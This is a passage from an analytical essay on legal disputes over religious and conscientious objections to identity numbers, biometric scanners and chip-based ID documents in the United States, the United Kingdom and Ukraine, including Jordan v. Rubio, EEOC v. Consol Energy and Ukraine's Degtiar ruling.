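This division can leave an objector with no law to rely on. George Ricks, an Idaho builder, refused to put his Social Security number on an application for a contractor's licence because he regarded the number as a form of the mark of the beast. Idaho asked for it because federal law requires states that want certain federal grants to collect licence applicants' numbers, so that officials can trace parents who owe child support. In a 2018 ruling summarised by Religion Clause, a blog on law and religion, an Idaho appeals court rejected his RFRA claim because he had not sued a federal defendant. It rejected his claim under Idaho's religious freedom statute because that statute conflicted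 with the federal child support law, which took precedence. His First Amendment claim failed under *Smith*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

The Idaho court may have been right about each statute, but the combined result is hard to defend. Congress had required its own demands on religious believers to pass strict scrutiny, yet it made such a demand here through a state licensing board. Ricks might have done better had he also sued the federal agency, though he would have had to show that a federal official, and not just the Idaho board, was responsible for the refusal to license him.

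### Passports and the Letter of No Record

The federal government issues passports itself, so RFRA applies to them directly. In 2019 David Carmichael, Lawrence Lewis and William Pakosz sued the State Department for requiring their Social Security numbers to renew their passports. They alleged that a government employee had said there was no way to appeal the department's refusal of a religious accommodation, according to a court opinion published by Justia. In 2020 a judge allowed their RFRA claim to go ahead.

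The men obtained passports before any court decided whether the demand was lawful. In the D.C. Circuit's *Carmichael v. Blinken* (2024), three appeal judges held that this made their requests for court orders moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer help them. The judges also rejected their claim for damages, because RFRA does not waive the federal government's immunity from paying them. The Supreme Court had decided in 2020 that people can use RFRA to sue individual federal officials for money, but those officials may claim their own immunity. Carmichael and Lewis then petitioned the Supreme Court. In August 2025, Solicitor General Sauer filed a *Waiver* (2025) giving up the government's right to respond unless the justices asked for a response.

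A court ruled on the merits of Abigail Carmichael Jordan's case. She has no Social Security number and believes that accepting one would treat the government as if it were God. Her parents, who share this belief, withheld her first name from the hospital when she was born because they feared a birth certificate would lead to a number. Jordan also believes she has a duty to evangelise abroad, for which she needs a passport.

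Her first application, in 2019, included a sworn explanation, a declaration by her father, a baptism certificate and a childhood immunisation record, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Jordan v. Rubio* (29 July 2025). The State Department also wanted a Letter of No Record, in which a state registrar confirms that the state has no birth record for the applicant. First-time applicants without a birth certificate must supply this letter. The department said fraudsters often use fake birth certificates or stolen identities, and that the letter helps to show that applicants are who they claim to be.

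Virginia, where Jordan was born, would issue the letter only if she filled in a form headed "Birth Certificate Information" with her name, her parents' names and the date and place of her birth. She feared that officials might treat the form as a request for a birth certificate, or use it to create a record that would reach the Social Security Administration. She refused to complete it, and the department denied her the passport. She appealed and heard nothing. Three years later she applied again with more evidence of her citizenship, and the department turned her down for the same reason.

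She sued in 2024, at first without a lawyer. Her court-appointed lawyer later asked Virginia's records office to search its files and issue the Letter of No Record. The office refused because it had found a partial birth certificate for a "Baby Girl Carmichael" that Jordan had not known about. But when the State Department's lawyer approached Virginia, the office sent the letter directly to him. The judgment does not explain how the office could certify having no record after finding one, which makes it harder to see the letter as an essential safeguard.

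The department then offered her a passport if she submitted a new application and photograph, and argued that the case was moot. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed and held that the effects of the department's earlier refusals had not ended, because those refusals had caused this extra work.

Under RFRA, Jordan first had to show a substantial burden on her religious exercise. The department relied on the filing-cabinet passage in *Roy* and on *Kaemmerling v. Lappin* (2008). Kaemmerling, a prisoner, believed that a government DNA database would prepare the way for the Antichrist. He lost because he objected only to what the FBI would do with his tissue sample, not to giving it. McFadden said Jordan's case was different because she objected to an act of her own, filling in the form. He also noted that five justices in *Roy* had thought the government could not make the parents supply the number.

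This distinction also matters for biometrics. A person who refuses to be photographed is in Jordan's position. Someone who accepts the photograph but objects to the template that software makes from it seems closer to Kaemmerling, and would probably fail at this first step even if the objection were just as sincere.

The department next argued that Jordan had the facts wrong, because no programme issues Social Security numbers to adults who request a birth certificate, and an adult who wants a number has to apply for one. McFadden accepted that this might well be true but thought it irrelevant. He relied on *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the Supreme Court refused to ask whether employers were reasonable to believe that paying for certain contraceptives made them complicit in abortion. He reasoned that how much risk of complicity a believer can tolerate is itself a religious judgement.

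That reasoning is generous because it protects a mistake about office procedure as long as the believer gives it religious significance. But Jordan had better grounds for her fear than the department acknowledged. Somebody had created a birth record for her without her family's knowledge, and she said a relative had received a number against his will. Little Bird of the Snow had also received her number through hospital paperwork that her mother forgot.

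Once Jordan had shown a burden, the department had to justify it under strict scrutiny. The department argued that the letter protected national security and the integrity of passports, and that one applicant could not be excused from a rule that bound the others. McFadden answered that RFRA requires deciding whether to excuse individual applicants. The department had not explained what harm excusing Jordan in particular would cause, and it conceded that the letter was not direct proof of citizenship.

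The department could have relied more here on Burger's point that a fraud check cannot depend on which applicants seem honest. Some of Jordan's evidence came from her family, and an impostor's relatives might sign false statements. McFadden didn't have to weigh that argument because the department's brief defended its interest without mentioning Jordan.

The ruling on the least restrictive means is better supported. Virginia law already allowed the records office to give the information directly to the federal government, and the office eventually did so. The department got the document it wanted without Jordan handling the form. If officials had asked the records office in 2019, they would have avoided the conflict without weakening the check. The department replied that it had no duty to fetch the letter for her, but RFRA can require the government to spend some money or effort on an accommodation.

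McFadden ordered the department to issue the passport using her existing photograph, which was two years old. ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Passport Paradox Tests Limits of Undefined Faith* reported that the case had gone to the D.C. Circuit. In late November 2026 the site's case page, *Abigail Carmichael Jordan v. U.S. Department of State*, still listed only the 2025 decision. That decision does not bind other courts because it is the ruling of a single trial judge.

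### A commercial driving permit in Michigan

Lindsay Dyda also had no Social Security number for religious reasons, and she had a letter from the Social Security Administration to prove that this was lawful. She applied for a commercial learner's permit in March 2024 and passed the knowledge tests, but Michigan turned her down because federal regulations required applicants to provide a number. The state also had a practical reason to want one. Congress set up a shared system in 1986 to let states check whether an applicant already held a commercial licence elsewhere, and its records include Social Security numbers, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Blocks Trump Administration's Unlawful Demand of CDL Drivers' Personal Information* (2026). As the title indicates, Michigan was by then fighting a federal demand for the same drivers' data, which gives some support to people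 who worry about where their numbers will end up.

Josette Tabor, who worked on the state's help desk, had never met a religious objector to the number, and neither had her manager. The manager asked the federal road safety agency, which replied that the requirement was mandatory, and Tabor passed this on. Dyda sued within the month. In September 2025, almost 18 months after the refusal, the agency gave Michigan a different reading, writing that states need to verify a number only "if the applicant has one or is required to have one". Ten days later Michigan told Dyda, through her lawyer, that she could book an appointment. It also agreed to accept her expired test results and to change its procedures for other applicants with religious exemptions.

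The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Dyda in July 2026 (*Dyda v. Michigan Secretary of State*, FindLaw). She still had no permit, but the judges held that her request for a court order was moot because Michigan had stopped asking for a Social Security number. The two sides disagreed about whether she still had to hand in a medical form and pay the fee. Jordan had avoided mootness partly by asking the court to order the passport itself, whereas Dyda had asked only for an end to the refusal, which had already happened. The judges also trusted Michigan not to return to its old rule, since its staff had sought federal advice before she sued.

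Dyda's claim against Tabor failed because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violate a clearly established right. The court thought a reasonable official could read *Roy* as allowing the demand for a number. It also described the Supreme Court as having upheld the requirement in that case. This overstates *Roy*, because the passages the court cites come from the part of Burger's opinion that only three justices supported. The immunity ruling is still reasonable, because a majority later adopted much of Burger's approach in *Smith*, and a help-desk worker who asks the federal regulator and follows its answer has done about as much as anyone could expect.

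RFRA played no part in the ruling because the remaining defendants were state officials, although they were enforcing a federal rule. Dyda succeeded in practice because of the agency's letter, but that kind of proof is not available to every objector. Her exemption from Social Security comes from a tax statute that covers only members of recognised religious sects opposed to insurance. Quaring, whose belief was largely her own, could not have obtained such proof.

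### Can officials cope with open-ended beliefs?

Burger warned in *Roy* that almost anything the government does could offend somebody's religion. He suggested that a believer in Norse mythology might refuse to file a tax return on a Wednesday because the day is named after Woden. ReligiousLiberty.TV raised a similar concern about *Jordan*, though it thought the judge had applied RFRA correctly. Jordan wanted the benefits of citizenship while refusing the records that establish it, and the passport she asked for would have its own number. The site argued that this inconsistency undercut her sincerity and that others could abuse exemptions for such loosely defined beliefs.

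It is fair to ask someone who objects to being "enumerated" about the passport number. Jordan could answer that a passport number belongs to a document and changes when the holder renews it, while a Social Security number normally follows a person for life. The department never disputed her sincerity. In other cases officials can look at how a person lives, and Quaring's use of a marker pen was better evidence of sincerity than any statement of doctrine. But people who object to a number rarely show it in such visible ways, so officials may often have to take the applicant's word for it.

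Judging by these cases, few people seem to ask for an exemption. In 1984 Muir counted four reported cases of religious objections to supplying a Social Security number for welfare. Forty years later, a help desk responsible for commercial licences across Michigan had never dealt with such an objection. But people who give in or go without the service don't appear in lawsuits. A clear and quick exemption would attract some of them, and perhaps some people who falsely claim to object, so the present figures are a better guide to demand under difficult procedures than under easy ones.

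Officials also met the claims with little effort. Virginia sent one letter, and Michigan had to revise its forms and internal systems after a letter from Washington. The federal tax authorities accepted other documents from an Indiana father who refused numbers for his children, and in 2017 a state court ruled that he could also claim his state tax deductions for them. These solutions worked because officials had another way to establish the same facts. Even Little Bird of the Snow was easy to find partly because her name was unique in the state's computer and her parents had supplied their own numbers. If a child had a common name and parents who also refused numbers, the child would have been harder to identify, and a claim for that child would have been harder to tell apart from a fraudulent one.

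## Biometric checks at work

The Religious Freedom Restoration Act restrains the federal government, so it generally does not help American workers whose private employers install fingerprint clocks. They rely instead on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans religious discrimination in employment. A West Virginia coal miner used it to challenge a hand scanner, and the court awarded him $586,860.

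### Beverly Butcher and the hand scanner

Beverly Butcher Jr. joined Consol Energy in April 1975 and moved to its Robinson Run mine in 1977, according to Burr & Forman's *Mining company doomed in resurrected 'mark of the beast' lawsuit*. He was an evangelical Christian and ordained minister with no disciplinary record. Shift foremen recorded the miners' hours manually until 2012, when Consol introduced a biometric scanner. Miners had to scan their right hands at the start and end of each shift, and the system linked the shape of the hand to a personnel number.

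Butcher believed that taking part in such a system with either hand would condemn him to everlasting punishment, and that the Antichrist would use it to identify his followers. In a letter to managers, he accepted that the scanner would not itself give him a mark or a number, but called it "a device leading up to that time when it will come to fruition", as the law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *"Mark of the Beast" Workplace Concerns Lead to Half-Million Dollar Verdict* (2017). His pastor also wrote in support. Butcher offered to report to his supervisor or punch a time clock instead.

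The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2018) describes how Chris Fazio, a human resources supervisor, then gave Butcher a letter from the scanner's manufacturer. The manufacturer explained that the device could not detect or place a mark on anyone's body. It also argued that Revelation mentions only the right hand and the forehead, so scanning the left hand should raise no religious concern. Fazio and the mine's superintendent, Mike Smith, asked Butcher to discuss this with his pastor.

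Consol had meanwhile been unable to enrol two miners with injured hands, so it let them type their personnel numbers on a keypad attached to the scanner. The company's witness later testified that this cost nothing, and would have cost nothing for Butcher either. But a senior human resources official wrote in an email, "let's make our religious objector use his left hand", and nobody told Butcher about the keypad.

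Butcher prayed and reread scripture for four days before he refused. Smith then handed him the disciplinary policy, which set written warnings for the first two missed scans, suspension for the third, and suspension with intent to discharge for the fourth. Butcher told the two men that he had no hobbies and wasn't ready to retire, and pleaded with them to find a way for him to keep his job. They would not, and he retired under protest, about five years earlier than he had planned. A few days later, his union told him about the keypad.

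The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued on Butcher's behalf. In January 2015 a jury of seven unanimously found against the company and awarded him $150,000. In August, Judge Frederick Stamp added $436,860.74 for lost pay and benefits, according to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015). He also barred the company for three years from refusing religious accommodations related to the hand scanner and ordered training for its staff.

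### Why the keypad decided the case

Title VII requires an employer to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship" to the business. In *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Consol Energy, Inc. et al* (2016), Judge Stamp of the US District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia set out the test. The worker must first show that a sincere religious belief conflicts with a job requirement, that he told the employer about it, and that the employer disciplined him for not complying. The employer must then show that it offered a reasonable accommodation or that any accommodation would have caused undue hardship.

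At the time, courts treated any cost more than "de minimis", or trifling, as undue hardship. Employers could usually meet this test easily, but Consol's witness had put the cost of the keypad at zero. The keypad also weakened any argument that accurate payroll records required everyone to scan a hand, because Consol already let two miners type in a number instead. In June 2017 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *EEOC v. Consol Energy*, holding that the jury could find that Consol had denied a sincere religious objector the same accommodation it gave other employees.

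The keypad would have worked for Butcher because he objected to the scan, not to his personnel number. It might not have worked for Hmingropuia in Mizoram, who objected to a universal number.

Consol's best argument was that its scanner did not conflict with Butcher's belief. He had admitted that the scanner would not mark him, so the company said he was worried only about what future technology might do. This argument relied on Butcher's own words, whereas the manufacturer's letter tried to correct his reading of the Bible. But Butcher had also testified that taking part in the system would itself be a pledge of allegiance to the Antichrist, so in his view the first scan would have been a sin whatever the technology later became.

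The appeal judges wrote that neither Consol nor the court could "question the correctness or even the plausibility of Butcher's religious understandings". The same principle protected Abigail Carmichael Jordan's fears about a birth record form. It also spares employers from having to judge religious beliefs, which they are badly placed to do. Consol needed to know only what Butcher would refuse to do, not what Revelation means, and he had told managers at their first meeting that he objected to scanning either hand. The offer to let him scan his left hand therefore followed the manufacturer's view of what he should believe rather than his actual belief.

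Consol said it had acted in good faith, and it had held several meetings with Butcher and involved senior managers. The EEOC replied in its *Reply Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Cross-Appellant* that the managers knew about Title VII and had decided by July 2012 that the only alternative they would offer religious objectors was to scan the left hand. The courts still refused punitive damages because they found too little evidence of what the law calls reckless indifference (Maatman and Karasik, 2017).

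The company also argued that it had not dismissed Butcher, and that he could have stayed and challenged any discipline through his union. Stamp answered that an employer must accommodate a worker when he asks, not only after an arbitrator orders it. The union did file a grievance after Butcher retired, but withdrew it because its agreement with the company did not cover religious discrimination. Consol took the dismissal question to the Supreme Court, along with a dispute over whether Butcher's pension should reduce the award, but no longer contested its duty to accommodate him. The court declined to hear the case in February 2018.

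### When the employer has no keypad

*Consol* leaves open how much an employer must spend if it has no other way to record attendance. *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) made it harder for such an employer to refuse an accommodation. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian postal worker, resigned after his employer disciplined him for refusing to work on Sundays. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the "de minimis" test, and an employer must now show that an accommodation would cause "substantial increased costs" in relation to the conduct of its business, as Howe on the Court (2023) reported. The court did not decide whether Groff should have had his Sundays off, according to the American Bar Association.

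Under the old test, the price of a second time clock might have been enough to justify an employer's refusal to accommodate a worker. Now a court must ask whether the cost is substantial for the particular business. For example, if a supervisor spent two minutes recording one worker's hours on each of 250 shifts a year, the task would take about eight hours annually. A large mining company would have difficulty showing that this cost is substantial. Under *Groff*, an employer also cannot count colleagues' dislike of a religious practice, or of the accommodation itself, as a hardship.

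Employers have a stronger argument about fraud. A worker can give a colleague his number or card and ask to be clocked in while he is absent, but a hand scanner makes this harder. A foreman at a mine can see who has arrived, but a firm whose staff work from home may never see them, and a face scan may be its best evidence that the person logging in is the one it hired. Such a firm could more plausibly claim substantial costs, though it would still have to explain why a video call with someone who knows the worker would not be enough, at least for workers who don't refuse all images.

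Most firms with AI-mediated checks will already have a fallback, because staff whom the system wrongly rejects still have to be paid. After *Consol*, an employer that lets those workers use a code or see a supervisor will find it hard to refuse a religious objector the same option. It could argue that a permanent exception carries more risk than an occasional failure, but the exception Consol made for two injured miners was more than occasional, because they could not scan their hands at all.

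Title VII may also protect some secular refusers, because EEOC regulations define religion to include moral or ethical beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious views. A settled moral objection to biometrics might therefore qualify, as it might under the European Convention.

### Serco Leisure's fingerprint and face scanners

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in Britain, began using biometric attendance checks in May 2017. On 23 February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ordered it to stop. According to the ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024), the order also covered Serco Jersey and seven community leisure trusts, and the scanners had processed the data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites.

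UK employers must have a lawful basis for processing personal data and must meet a separate condition when they use biometric data to identify people. *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that Serco had established neither and had also treated its staff unfairly. The regulator found that the company had not shown why it needed face or fingerprint scans when ID cards or fobs could record attendance less intrusively. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Bans Serco Leisure's Use of Facial Recognition for Employee Attendance* reports that Serco had also presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and had offered employees no alternative.

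A fob proves only that somebody presented it, so it is an imperfect substitute for a biometric scan. Serco might have been able to justify the scanners with good evidence that staff were clocking in for absent colleagues and that managers had no other way to stop them. The ICO put the burden of proof on the employer, just as Justice Abella thought the Supreme Court of Canada should have put it on the government in the Hutterites' case.

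The ICO gave Serco and the trusts three months to end the biometric checks and delete the data, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO issues warning on biometric employee tracking, guidance for businesses*. This applied to employees whatever they believed. A Serco lifeguard who shared Butcher's fears would have benefited without writing to managers, producing a pastor's letter or answering questions about the Antichrist. So would a colleague who had worn fingertips or disliked being scanned. The American injunction, by contrast, let Consol go on scanning every miner who had no religious objection.

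The British approach protects more people, but it gives a conscientious refuser no personal right. If an employer can prove that it needs biometrics, perhaps to control access to a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, the data protection argument may fail for everybody. An objector would then have to explain the belief and rely on the Equality Act 2010, which protects religious and some philosophical beliefs. The Act lets an employer apply a rule that disadvantages believers only if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

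Both Consol and Serco had chosen their own attendance systems, so they could have changed them. An employer has much less freedom when the state prescribes the check. American courts have held, for instance, that Title VII does not require an employer to break federal law for a worker who refuses to supply a Social Security number.

### The UK's plan for a digital ID to get a job

UK employers must check that people have the right to work before hiring them. On 26 September 2025 the government announced that a new digital ID would be mandatory for these checks by the end of the Parliament, which could run until July 2029. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said "you will not be able to work in the UK" without one. British citizens would have needed it as well as migrants, according to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026). People who did not work, such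 as pensioners, could have gone without it.

The ID would have been stored on the holder's phone and included a name, date of birth, nationality or residency status, and a photograph "as the basis for biometric security", according to the UK government's *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*. Ministers promised face-to-face help for people who struggled with the technology, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that physical alternatives would have been available to people without smartphones. These measures would have helped people who could not use the app, but not those who refused to enrol or be photographed.

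The scheme would have been effectively compulsory for almost anyone who needed a wage, though voluntary for pensioners. Workers could not have avoided the scheme by hiring someone else, as Chief Justice McLachlin suggested the Hutterites could do with drivers, because they would have had to prove their own right to work. Self-employment might have remained open to some people, but the government was also preparing to tighten checks in the gig economy.

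The government argued that existing checks often relied on copies of paper records, which people could forge. It said a digital check would be quicker for honest applicants and would produce data on which businesses were carrying out checks, helping the Home Office find employers who were hiring illegally. These aims are legitimate, and reliable records would make enforcement easier.

It was less clear that the new ID was needed to achieve these aims. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, Dunlop and Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that ministers never explained why employers in the shadow economy would check a digital ID more diligently than the papers they were already supposed to check. A better document stops applicants from deceiving honest employers but does little about employers who pay in cash and ask for no documents, although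 such firms might stand out for having no record of checks.

Nearly three million people signed a parliamentary petition against the UK government's digital ID plan, the second-largest total on record, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Amnesty International UK warned of new risks of discrimination, including in policing. In a November 2025 poll cited in Computing's *Government backtracks on digital ID*, the main worries were large data breaches, official mismanagement of personal data, loss of privacy and the exclusion of older people or those without smartphones. Many people disliked the digital form in particular. An Ipsos poll in July 2025 found 58% support for physical ID cards, but by September only 38% supported a digital ID.

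Signing a petition is not conscientious refusal, and many signatories would probably have enrolled if their jobs had depended on it. Some of their worries were practical, and better security or a plastic card might have eased them. But the number of signatories gave the objectors political influence that 250 Hutterites in Alberta did not have.

In January 2026, ministers conceded that the new ID would be voluntary and that employers could accept other digital proof, including biometric passports. The government still wanted all right-to-work checks to be digital by 2029. The concession helped people who distrusted the new scheme, but not those who objected to photographs or to any digital check, because a biometric passport contains a photograph and paper checks were still due to end.

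In July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped the scheme. He had been a junior minister responsible for the Blair government's identity cards, which a later government abolished. His spokesperson said the time and money would go where they were most needed, such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years, but Dunlop and Rutter noted that the government had never funded the scheme, so there were no savings to redirect. Burnham did not criticise the plan on rights grounds, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Digital ID scrapped and ECHR jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal* (2026) observed. His decision therefore set no legal limit on a future government reviving the scheme.

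Right-to-work checks remain compulsory. Draft Home Office rules would extend them to gig, agency and contract workers from 1 October 2026 (Croft, 2026, *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October*). Dunlop and Rutter expect the checks to become digital, with private firms doing much of the verification.

British and Irish citizens can still prove their right to work with a birth or adoption certificate, which has no photograph, but they must normally also show an official document giving their National Insurance number. This option suits people who refuse to be photographed or scanned, but not those who refuse an identifying number. If the government stops accepting these documents, people who refuse photographs or scans will also need an exemption or another form of proof.

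## Ukraine's paper passport for religious objectors

In 2018, Ukraine's Supreme Court ordered officials to issue a paper identity document to a woman who objected on religious grounds to the chip card that had replaced it. The ruling should have applied to others with the same objection, but in early 2026 the migration service was still turning applicants away unless they had their own court order.

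### From booklet to chip card

Ukrainians use an internal passport to prove their identity within the country. The older kind is a 16-page booklet with a pasted photograph. It never expires, though officials must paste in new photographs when the holder turns 25 and 45. Parliament's 1992 passport regulation, which is still in force, allows either a booklet or a card.

In 2012 parliament created the Unified State Demographic Register, a database of people's details and identity documents. The system gives each person a permanent record number when officials first enter them, as Ukraine's Supreme Court (2020) explained in a dispute over a booklet photograph. The new passport card draws on this register. Its chip holds a digitised face and signature, plus fingerprints if the holder agrees. The government began issuing the cards to first-time applicants in January 2016. That November, after parliament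 amended the law to help win visa-free travel to the European Union, the government stopped accepting applications for chipless passports.

The woman in the photograph dispute refused the card, citing her religious convictions and a fear that it would harm people. In 2025, a mother in the Chernivtsi region asked a court to make officials give her son a booklet without sending any data about him or his parents to the register, assigning him a record number, or digitising his face, signature or fingerprints. A card without a chip would not satisfy objectors like her, because the record number would remain. Courts have also connected the card with the right to one's own name, since the chip encodes the holder's name. Orthodox critics of Russian taxpayer numbers similarly feared that a number would replace the name.

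### Natalia Degtiar's case

Natalia Degtiar, from Korosten in the Zhytomyr region, sued the migration service on 30 November 2017. According to Ukrainian News' *Supreme Court Forbids Ukrainians to Reject ID-Cards on Basis of Religious Convictions* (2018), she argued that the law still allowed both forms of passport, so citizens had a right to a card but no obligation to get one. The Supreme Court took hers as a model case, meaning that it would decide her case first and lower courts would have to take its conclusions into account in the many similar disputes.

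Other objectors therefore had much to lose when a panel of the court's administrative division rejected her claim on 26 March 2018. The migration service had issued 1.1 million cards the previous year. Degtiar appealed, and other people joined her appeal. On 19 September the Grand Chamber, the Supreme Court's highest formation, overturned the decision and ordered the Korosten office to issue her a booklet, but rejected the rest of her claim.

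The judges first asked whether the card-only rule was lawful. Article 22 of the constitution bars new laws from narrowing existing rights, and the judges found that the register law had in effect abolished the right to a passport without a chip. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any restriction on private life to have a clear basis in law, and they held that the 2016 amendments did not meet this requirement because they could be read in more than one way.

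Part of this reasoning is doubtful. If Article 22 protects every existing kind of document, the state can never retire one. The register law also provides that the passport is a card with a chip, which seems clear, but it elsewhere mentions documents in booklet form, and parliament had left the 1992 regulation in place. The judges had better grounds for saying that the rules contradicted each other than for saying that nobody could tell what parliament wanted.

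On proportionality, the Grand Chamber found that the card-only rule placed an excessive burden on people and was not necessary in a democratic society. It accepted that a social group's fear of harm to private life was enough to show interference by the state, without proof that the card had harmed anyone. The Ukrainian judges thus gave the benefit of the doubt to the objectors, whereas the Canadian Supreme Court had given it to Alberta, which could not say how much fraud its photo rule would prevent.

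The state had a security argument, because criminals can replace a pasted photograph more easily than an image stored on a chip. Judgments from 2026 repeat the Grand Chamber's conclusion on proportionality at length, but they contain no estimate of how often people forge booklets or how much forgery cards prevent. A government with good evidence on those points might do better in a future case.

The judges found the law discriminatory because it treated citizens differently according to when they came to need a passport. Someone who received a booklet at 16 in 2015 could keep it for life, while a younger sibling with the same beliefs had to take a card. Most changes in the law treat people differently by date, so this was probably the weakest of the three grounds, but it shows that the state was still prepared to recognise millions of booklets.

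Outside Ukraine, the ruling matters most for its broader principle that the state must carry out its functions without forcing people to consent to the processing of their personal data. According to the summary in the Supreme Court's *Key Decisions of the Supreme Court for 2018*, new technology must not be compulsory or leave people without an alternative, and anyone who refuses it must be able to use traditional methods of identification.

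This principle does not mention religion. The court also defined later cases matching Degtiar's as those in which a migration office had refused someone a booklet and the dispute concerned that person's refusal to consent to data processing. A secular objector could meet both conditions. The judges may have based the right on consent for a constitutional reason. Article 35 protects religious freedom but also bars people from refusing to obey the law on religious grounds, and basing the right on consent avoided a direct conflict with that rule.

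### A court order for every passport

In April 2019 the Cabinet of Ministers responded with a narrow rule. Until parliament settles the future of the booklet, the migration service may issue one only to a citizen who has a final court decision ordering it to do so. An Interior Ministry procedure from June 2019 requires applicants to submit that decision, a birth certificate and two photographs.

In October 2025, a local office in the Chernivtsi region applied this rule to a 16-year-old boy who had asked for a booklet because of his religious convictions and refused to let officials process his data. Two days after the date on his application, the office turned him down because he had no court order. His mother sued, and the Chernivtsi District Administrative Court (2026) ruled for him on 4 February. The judge pointed out that the boy could not have obtained a court order without first going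 to court. The judgment granted the claim in full, but its order mentions only the booklet, not the mother's demand to keep her son out of the register.

The Rivne District Administrative Court (2026) treated the same problem differently. In July 2025 an office refused a booklet to a 15-year-old girl because the older rules set the minimum age at 16. The service also argued that the law gave nobody extra rights because of religious belief. On 6 January 2026 the judge ordered the office to issue the booklet, reasoning that the register law requires a passport from the age of 14 and outranks the older rules. But the judge would not declare the refusal unlawful, because the girl had not shown that she had submitted all the required papers. These included the court decision, which she could get only through this lawsuit.

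An applicant in Kharkiv, who had returned to a premarital surname after a divorce, waited much longer. The applicant requested a new booklet on 4 November 2024, citing religious views. The service refused nine days later and never filed a defence. The Kharkiv District Administrative Court (2026) ruled for the applicant on 28 January 2026, almost 15 months after the application, and listed the judge's many absences for leave, training and medical treatment. The court also wrote that the applicant should get the booklet because they had turned 14, even though they were already divorced. Judges seem to be reusing text from earlier rulings, which suggests that these cases have become routine.

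Similar cases also recurred in the Volyn region. On 12 January the Volyn District Administrative Court (2026) decided a suit against the migration office in the small town of Ratne. Eleven days later it ruled against the same office, which had again refused an applicant a booklet because she had no court order. On 5 February it ruled for a third teenager, against a neighbouring office that said it had no technical means of issuing booklets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 rule, under which the service issues booklets to people who win in court.

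The judgments in Chernivtsi, Rivne, Kharkiv and the two successful Volyn cases describe no test of belief, such as letters from priests or questions about doctrine. The judges decided all five cases on paper, without a hearing, and the two Volyn judgments do not mention religion at all. Objectors are spared the kind of evidence that Abigail Carmichael Jordan had to assemble for her American passport because the right depends on refusing consent.

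The judges in these cases don't examine sincerity, which undermines the best argument for making people sue, that a judge can screen out applicants who merely dislike the new card. The lawsuit tests whether a family is persistent and can draft a claim, which has little to do with conscience. Believers who are poor, old or afraid of courts are the most likely to give up and take the card, or go without a passport.

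Officials at the counter can fairly answer some of this criticism, because the constitution allows them to act only as the law provides and the Cabinet's rule forbids them to issue a booklet without a court order. An official in Ratne who ignored the rule could be in trouble. The fault lies mainly with the Cabinet and parliament, which have had since 2018 to let offices apply the Grand Chamber's ruling directly. The state also pays for the delay. In four of the five cases the judge ordered the service to repay the filing fee of 1,211 hryvnias, and in the 2020 photograph dispute the Supreme Court awarded the woman 14,999 hryvnias for her lawyer.

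A person who sues may also lose, as Nataliia Yazhyk did. She asked for a booklet to replace a lost passport and for all her data to be removed from the register. She objected to one database combining information collected for different purposes, such as biometric, health and tax data. In February 2025 a court in Odesa rejected her claim, and an appeal court agreed that June. Both held that receiving a plastic card did not interfere with her private life at all, according to the Constitutional Court of Ukraine's *On Refusal to Open Constitutional Proceedings on the Complaint of Nataliia Yazhyk* (2025). This is very hard to reconcile with the Grand Chamber's ruling. Her demand for deletion may have made her case look different, but it does not justify refusing her the booklet. The Supreme Court would not hear a further appeal, and in October the Constitutional Court declined her complaint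 because she had disagreed with the register law without properly arguing that it was unconstitutional.

### Doing without a taxpayer number

Ukraine's exemption from taxpayer numbers predates the chip card, and objectors can use it without going to court. The 2010 Tax Code lets people who refuse the number on religious grounds notify the tax office and have a mark placed in their passport, recording their right to make any payment using its series and number. The tax authorities then keep their records under their name and these passport details. Employers use the same information to pay wages and withhold tax, and banks can use it to open accounts. The tax office in Lviv still offered this service for passport booklets in August 2026, when it revised the information card *Entering in the Passport of a Citizen of Ukraine (in Booklet Form) a Mark on the Right* (2025).

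This is an exemption in the strict sense because it covers only people with a religious objection. Yazhyk, who worries about combined databases, would not qualify unless she also had a religious reason. But a believer can get a decision from a tax office instead of a judge, and can be paid and hold a bank account without accepting the number. Stephen Roy's family in Pennsylvania lost welfare payments because they had no similar arrangement.

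The believer still has a passport number, so the exchange helps only people whose objection is to a permanent personal number. Because the number changes with each new passport, the employer, the bank and the tax office must all connect the new one to the old records when a believer loses a passport or changes surname. Payroll or banking software designed around the ten-digit taxpayer number may also reject a passport number, in which case the believer has to find a clerk who knows the rule.

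### What a booklet can still do

The passport booklet remains a full identity document for in-person use inside Ukraine. The 1992 regulation makes it valid for contracts, banking and powers of attorney, and its holders avoid having to renew a card every four years as minors and every ten as adults. The Supreme Court has protected the booklet against some indirect pressure. In 2020 it held that officials must paste in the photograph due at 25, and that a person who misses the deadline at 45 may face a penalty but keeps the right to use the booklet (Smokovych, Melnyk-Tomenko and colleagues, *Collection of Legal Positions of the Supreme Court on the Protection of Civil and Political Rights*, 2024).

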